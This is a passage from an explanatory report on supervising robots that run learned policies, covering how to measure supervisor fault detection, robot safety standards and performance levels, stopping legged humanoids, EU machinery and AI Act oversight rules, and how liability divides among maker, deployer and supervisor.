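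Developers have to measure $\lambda$ in unassisted runs of the real tasks. If they see no failures, they need about 300 hours of runs to show that the rate is no higher than 0.01. To estimate $n$ and $r$, they can insert faults as described earlier and count how many the supervisor notices in time and how many of those she puts right. The different kinds of fault should occur in the same proportions as in the policy's real failures, or the average will be wrong.

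A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of faults a supervisor notices. If she notices 45 of 50 inserted faults, her true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. With the other inputs unchanged, one failure would get through every 34 to 77 hours. Instead of estimating each input separately, the developers could count the failures that get through in ordinary supervised use. To confirm a rate of one every 182 hours this way, they would need about 546 hours in which no failures got through. The result would depend on that supervisor's performance, so it wouldn't carry over to a different supervisor, a longer shift or more robots per person.

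### What an informative claim reports

Epoch AI assesses a robot on a task by its success rate and the ways it fails, its speed compared with a person's, its cost and operating constraints, and how well it handles new places and objects. It excludes scripted and teleoperated routines, which most industrial robots now in use run. A claim about a supervised robot also has to describe the supervision. The table applies this to the three recent claims.

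| | Helix 2.5 | BMW pilot | SRT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one attempt | A whole chore | No success count, only totals | A 17-step procedure |
| Attempts and failures | 420, of which 183 failed | Over 90,000 parts, failures unknown | 8, none failed |
| Help during the attempt | A safety intervention counted as failure | Unknown | None |
| New to the robot | Homes and objects | Same plant throughout | The individual organs |
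| Who measured it | Figure | The companies | The developers |
| Rate of harm | Unknown | Unknown | Not measurable on organs outside a body |

Figure's report on Helix 2.5 comes closest to what a buyer needs, and completing it would take little extra work. Figure already has to record each safety intervention, because the intervention decides the score, so it could publish the total. Results for each home and each chore, and the reasons for the failures, would also help.

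A claim about a supervised robot should also include how many people were watching, how long their shifts were, what they could do, and whether they helped before or after the attempt by laying out objects or resetting the scene. It should include who chose the tasks and when, since a company that picks them after seeing the results can choose only those that went well. If the policy changed during the test, the results should be reported separately for each version.

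Much of this fits into a short paragraph, which for the table-clearing robot might read: "In 100 five-minute attempts in 20 homes that were new to it, the robot cleared the table 70 times without help (95% interval 60% to 79%, if the attempts are independent) and 22 more times with help. One supervisor watched each attempt throughout. She stepped in 25 times, for 24 seconds on average. Two glasses broke, so the true breakage rate could be as high as 7 in 100 attempts. An outside laboratory chose the homes beforehand and counted the results." A buyer could use this to decide whether to stay in the room while the robot works.

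## Safety functions, legal duties and responsibility

A robot's hand can crush a finger before a supervisor reacts, and the learned model may keep moving the hand afterwards. Manufacturers therefore add safety functions, which are stops and limits separate from the model, engineered to a stated probability of dangerous failure. Most of them work whether or not anybody is watching, but a person has to press the emergency stop.

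### What each protection senses and what it misses

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, came out in February 2025. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who sits on robot safety committees, describes its main safety functions. An emergency stop ends all hazardous movement when a person presses a button. A sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light curtain. The standard calls for protective stops to be more reliable than emergency stops. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), emergency stops may back up other protections but not replace them. A company that relies mainly on a supervisor with an emergency stop button would have trouble meeting that rule.

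The standard also requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimetres a second. At that speed, the hand travels about 28 centimetres in the 1.1 seconds that, by the earlier estimate, a person needs to stop it.

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot when someone comes near. Scanners, cameras or sensors in the arm measure the distance, and the robot must be able to stop before the two can touch. In simplified form, the distance it has to keep is

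$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_b) + v_r\,t_r + d_b + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's, $t_r$ the system's reaction time, $t_b$ the braking time, $d_b$ the distance the robot covers while braking, and $C$ a margin for sensor error. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.2, it has to stay 58 centimetres from the person, plus the margin $C$. The person's own movement accounts for most of that distance, so slowing the arm helps little unless it also brakes sooner. Two people at a kitchen counter are often closer than that, so a robot that kept this distance while helping with dinner would be stopped much of the time.

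Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. Umbreit distinguishes a hand trapped against a table from an upper arm that the robot pushes aside. The standard limits both force and pressure, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on less skin. A push of 50 newtons exerts 5 newtons per square centimetre through a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 500 through a knife edge of 0.1 square centimetres. A factory engineer can measure the one tool her robot carries, but a household robot may switch between a sponge and a bread knife.

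A software filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes dangerous commands. One common design picks the movement closest to the policy's that still respects a limit:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'}\ \lVert a' - a_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,a') \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The quantity $h$ is the distance of the robot's hand from a forbidden zone, $\dot h$ is how fast that distance changes, and $\gamma$ sets how conservative the filter is. With $\gamma$ at 1 per second, a hand 20 centimetres from the zone may approach at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the permitted speed falls to zero at the edge. If the policy commands 0.5 metres a second towards the zone at that distance, the filter cuts this to 0.2 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The filter relies on estimated positions, so it can't protect a child's hand that the camera has missed. It can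 also hold the robot in a situation that was absent from the policy's training, where the policy keeps commanding movement that the filter blocks. Although the filter is useful software, it is a safety function only if engineers build it and its sensors to a stated failure rate.

| Protection | What it senses | What it does | Harms it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A pressed button | Stops hazardous movement | Anything that people notice too late |
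| Protective stop | A person in a monitored area | Stops hazardous movement | Harm outside that area |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Distance to a person | Slows, then stops | A glass dropped on the floor |
| Force limiting | Contact force, often from joint torque | Limits the push or stops | Hot or sharp things in the hand |
| Software filter | Estimated positions and speeds | Changes the command | Obstacles missing from its map |

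None of these would stop a robot from putting a metal bowl in the microwave, because the movement is slow and gentle and nobody is near the arm. The robot could hand somebody the wrong medicine just as gently. Preventing such harms requires identifying the object and its purpose, which usually takes another learned model that makes its own mistakes. Sometimes a designer can use a simple sensor or restriction instead. For example, a metal detector in the gripper could block the microwave step, or the robot could have no means of switching the microwave on. For everything else, the household depends on the planner's questions and on the supervisor noticing mistakes.

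The same limit applies to certified robots. Mantis Robotics (2026), a Californian company, announced that the testing firm SGS had certified its MR-1 arm, which works without a fence by sensing nearby objects and adjusting its speed. This is an advance if the arm performs as the company describes, but the certificate covers how the arm moves and stops, not whether a model will choose the right object to pick up.

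### One dangerous failure in a million hours

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one every | Typical use in ISO 10218:2025 |
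|---|---|---|---|
| PL b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | Very weak robots (class 1) |
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours | Emergency stop |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 hours | Protective stop, reduced speed |

The old edition of ISO 10218 required performance level (PL) d for nearly every safety function. The new one gives each function a default level, which a designer can change after a more thorough risk assessment. Sources disagree about how binding the list of defaults is. IBF Solutions calls the annex informative, whereas IDEC, a maker of safety switches, calls the annex on safety-function performance normative, meaning mandatory.

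Testing alone can't realistically show that a function meets PL d. By the $3/T$ rule from the last section, a developer who wants 95% confidence in a rate below one per million hours needs

$$T = \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

without a dangerous failure. One robot would have to run for 342 years. The 96 robots in the fleet study would need more than three and a half years of continuous operation, and a significant change to the software would make the earlier hours much weaker evidence.

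Engineers get round this by calculating the rate from parts whose failure rates they already have, and by using two channels that can each stop the robot alone. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$ of once in 100,000 hours, a self-test finds a failed channel within $T = 24$ hours, and a share $\beta$ of 2% of failures disables both channels at once. The rate at which both are out of action is roughly

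$$\lambda_{\text{both}} \approx \lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda = 2.4\times10^{-9} + 2\times10^{-7}$$

or about once in five million hours, which is within PL d. The shared failures account for almost all of it. ISO 13849-1 also sets rules for how engineers write and check safety software, because a programming error affects both channels in the same way.

This method doesn't carry over to a learned policy. Two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image, so $\beta$ is close to 1 and the second copy adds almost no protection. Two differently trained networks would help more, but there are no reference figures for how often they fail together in an unfamiliar kitchen.

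A success rate can't fill the gap either. The best phone-packing policy in the fleet study failed in 2 of 120 trials. At two and a half minutes a trial, that is one failure every 2.5 hours. Even if only one failure in a thousand were dangerous, there would be one dangerous failure every 2,500 hours, a rate 400 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is unfair in that the policy is meant to pack phones, while a safety function is meant to stop the arm. But it shows that a manufacturer can't drop the protective stop just because the policy has become very good.

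The performance level covers only how often a safety function fails to do what its designers specified. A force limiter can therefore meet PL d without stopping the robot from putting the bowl in the microwave.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An arm bolted to a table can usually lose power without falling over because its brakes hold the joints, but a two-legged robot stays up only because its computer keeps correcting its balance. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, made this distinction in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) and named falling after a loss of power as a new hazard that a standard must address.

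If cutting the power makes a robot fall, the fall can do far more harm than the movement it was meant to stop. A 35-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 65 centimetres above the floor releases up to about 220 joules when it collapses. A hand and forearm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, moving at half a metre a second, carry 0.5 joules. Somebody who cuts the power because the hand is drifting towards a toddler may drop the whole robot on the child.

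The alternatives are to freeze the arms while the legs keep balancing, or to have the robot kneel, sit or lie down before the power goes off. Each requires the battery, motors, balance sensors and balance software to keep working, so they all become part of the safety function. A balance controller is much harder to assess than a relay that cuts the power, which is a simple device with well-known failure rates. If developers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, as they often do, they face the three-million-hour problem again.

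A controlled stop is also slower than cutting power. If the gripper has trapped somebody's finger, three seconds is too long to wait for the robot to kneel. A sensible design would open or relax the hand at once while the legs keep the robot standing, although a sudden arm movement shifts its weight. Factories can protect people from falls by using an overhead tether or keeping them at least the robot's height away. Neither is practical in a kitchen, where a wheeled base that stays upright without power may be the better choice.

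The European Union's Machinery Regulation is a poor fit for robots that need power to stay balanced. After a normal stop, a machine must cut power to its motors, unless operation requires the power to stay on and the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements, so kneeling could qualify. But a loss of power must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. A humanoid with a flat battery can hardly meet these requirements. Where the state of the art makes full compliance impossible, the Regulation accepts a design that comes as close as possible. It isn't clear that this exception covers a legged robot if a wheeled one could do the same job.

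No finished international standard covers mobile robots at industrial sites that could become unstable without power. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and that the service-robot standard excludes industrial sites. An ISO group of more than 120 experts from 17 countries is writing ISO 25785-1 to close this gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, and Franklin expects publication around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, has listed a project for a European version since January 2026.

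Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so whether it covers a humanoid could depend on who is steering. Part 1 covers the robot, and a later part will cover its installation. Household robots fall under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. In June 2026, ISO described the new edition of that standard as a final draft awaiting approval.

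### When a robot's model falls under the EU rules

Standards are voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to IBF Solutions, the EU gave ISO 10218:2025 this status under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The Machinery Regulation replaces that Directive on 20 January 2027. ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and robots that serve the public (ISO, 2025), so the maker of a home humanoid can't rely on it.

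The most important legal question about a robot's model is whether it performs a safety function. A network that detects people and triggers the protective stop performs one, but a policy that clears a table usually doesn't if a separate system limits the arm's force and stops it near people. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety systems that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can assess most other robots themselves.

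The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out. A policy that retrains during a session, like TIDE's, seems a clear case. A network that learned from data and then stays fixed is less clear, because it no longer evolves but nobody wrote its behaviour by hand. A cautious manufacturer would assume that such a network counts, rather than risk finding out after the product is on sale.

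The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that sector requires an outside assessment of the product. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, narrowed the Act's definition of a safety component. AI used only for convenience or automation no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer could describe clearing tables as a convenience, but not if the robot also picks up pans of hot oil, because a failure could then burn someone.

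The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For other high-risk AI, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

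The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so it might not cover a humanoid that does chores and connects by Wi-Fi. The table gives a plausible reading of the rules for four robots, but no court has tested it.

| Robot | Main product law | Human oversight duties from the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Factory humanoid with a learned policy and separate safety functions | Machinery Regulation, own assessment | Probably none |
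| The same humanoid with learned person detection that triggers its stop | Machinery Regulation, outside assessment if "self-evolving" | Matching duties by 2 August 2028 |
| Home humanoid classed as an appliance | Radio equipment rules | Only if it needs an outside assessment for safety reasons |
| Surgical robot that needs outside assessment | Medical device rules | Direct, from 2 August 2028 |

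On this reading, the legal duty to provide human oversight might not cover the household robots that most need it. A robot policy for clearing tables doesn't perform a safety function, so the law may treat it as low-risk, even though a person is the only protection against many of its mistakes.

### What the rules ask of human oversight

*Article 14* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. The stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", so a button that makes a humanoid collapse would not be enough.

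Article 14 mentions automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Research on vigilance gives little reason to expect that a warning will keep people alert. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of faults that overseers must catch. A regulator could still help enforce the requirement that systems be "effectively" overseen by asking for the results of tests with deliberately inserted faults.

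Companies that use a high-risk system, which the EU AI Act calls deployers, also have duties. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, they must appoint overseers with competence, training and authority. A cleaning firm that operates robots would be a deployer, but a family that uses a robot privately would not, so nobody has to train the parent who supervises it.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more concrete. Its instructions to designers include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is close to Bainbridge's advice. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must communicate what they are going to do and why. A planner's text can partly meet this requirement, but a VLA with no readable plan would need an extra component. The control system must also keep such a machine within its "defined task and movement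 space". That space is easy to define for a welding robot. For a robot sold to do whatever its owner asks, the definition must either be very broad or cover fewer chores than the advertising suggests.

Some of its rules concern remote supervisors directly. An autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that sends a remote person information and alerts her to danger. She may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only when she can see its working area and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. A person who steers the arms to fold laundry, as Tau's operators do, does much more than supervise in this sense. In Europe, she would probably count as an operator under the rules for remote control, which require a machine to stop automatically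 if it doesn't receive a valid signal within a set time.

These rules put safety before availability. When the network fails, every supervised robot has to stop at once, so the safe waiting state described earlier is a legal matter as well as a practical one. The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while it follows a remote operator's orders, and the operator can't override its protective stop.

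The Regulation also limits learning. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine learns. A robot could learn from a supervisor's corrections to grip a mug better, but not to raise its own force limit.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, often despite having had little real control over it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers at the operator's expense. Elish studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which pilots suddenly had to fly by hand after ice blocked the speed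 sensors and the autopilot disconnected. She argued that in both cases public attention focused on human error and overlooked the design that had put the operators in that position.

The legal aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits her argument. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame because she had chosen to stream a television show, but Uber had chosen to delay the braking and to leave one person alone in the car.

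A supervisor of several robots could easily end up in a worse position. Suppose she covers ten robots, one asks for help beside a hot stove, and a towel catches fire before she answers. The log shows that she had a stop button and didn't press it for two minutes. Someone would have to check the staffing plan to see that two minutes was about the average wait. If she had been watching, and the robot's hand had hit someone 0.6 seconds after leaving its normal path, the log would again show a supervisor who failed to act, although hardly anybody could have acted in time.

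There is still a serious case for naming a responsible person. When designers, data suppliers, managers and operators all contribute to an accident, each can blame the others, and the injured person may get no answer from any of them. A named person has a reason to object before an accident, and can refuse to run a robot whose alarm doesn't work. Colleagues also know whom to tell about a near miss. Nobody can usefully punish a robot, so the duty to take care has to belong to a person.

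This argument is strongest for someone who can change the arrangement. A manager who sets the number of robots per supervisor, approves software updates and can withdraw the fleet has real control over the risk, unlike a supervisor who can only press "stop". Companies could name both, holding the supervisor responsible for paying attention and the manager for whether attention was enough. A fair investigator would then ask whether an attentive, trained person in the supervisor's place would probably have prevented the harm. If tests with inserted faults show that such people catch 45% of faults of that kind, the supervisor's miss alone is weak evidence about her conduct.

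An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warned that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking. China is trying to assign duties more widely. In December 2026, its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that, if adopted, would define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

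### How liability divides among maker, deployer and supervisor

The blame the public assigns can differ a good deal from the compensation a court orders. Under civil law, an injured person can usually sue any of several parties, and the test for liability is different for each.

| | Main ground for liability | What the injured person has to show | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Defective product | A defect, damage and a link between them | The force limit didn't work |
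| Deployer | Its own carelessness, or that of its employees | Lack of reasonable care | Ten robots for one untrained supervisor |
| Supervisor | Her own carelessness | Lack of reasonable care | She ignored an alarm to watch a film |

Makers have the strictest liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect under certain conditions. A court can also take into account that a product keeps learning after it is sold, so a maker can't simply blame a robot's faulty behaviour on what it learned in the customer's home.

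One rule in the Directive works against the moral crumple zone. If a defect and another person's mistake together cause damage, the maker's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink. Suppose a cleaning firm's robot puts a metal bowl in a customer's microwave and the kitchen burns. The remote supervisor had five seconds to object but was reading her messages. If the court finds the robot defective, the maker owes the customer full compensation despite the supervisor's mistake. The customer may also claim from the cleaning firm, because employers are generally liable for their employees' careless mistakes at work. How the maker and the firm then share the cost depends on national law and their contract. Suing the supervisor herself is often less worthwhile, since she has less money than either company.

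It is harder to decide whether the robot was defective. The maker would argue that no policy is perfect and that it told users in the manual to keep metal out of the microwave. The customer would argue that a household robot should recognise a metal bowl, or that a cheap detector would have prevented the fire. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to take the current state of science and technology into account to avoid liability. That standard changes over time, so a robot that doesn't ask a person before using a microwave will be harder to defend once most competitors' robots do.

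A safety certificate is good evidence that the maker took care over collisions and crushing, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because those protections weren't meant to prevent the fire. A company that advertises its robot as working unsupervised also can't easily argue afterwards that the owner should have been watching.

An owner who supervises her own robot has less protection than the cleaning firm's customer, because a court can reduce or refuse her compensation if her own carelessness contributed to her injury. A maker could therefore benefit from instructing her to watch the robot at all times, although few people could do so for long. A court that took the research on attention seriously would give such an instruction little weight and would ask whether the robot was safe with an ordinary owner who sometimes looked away.
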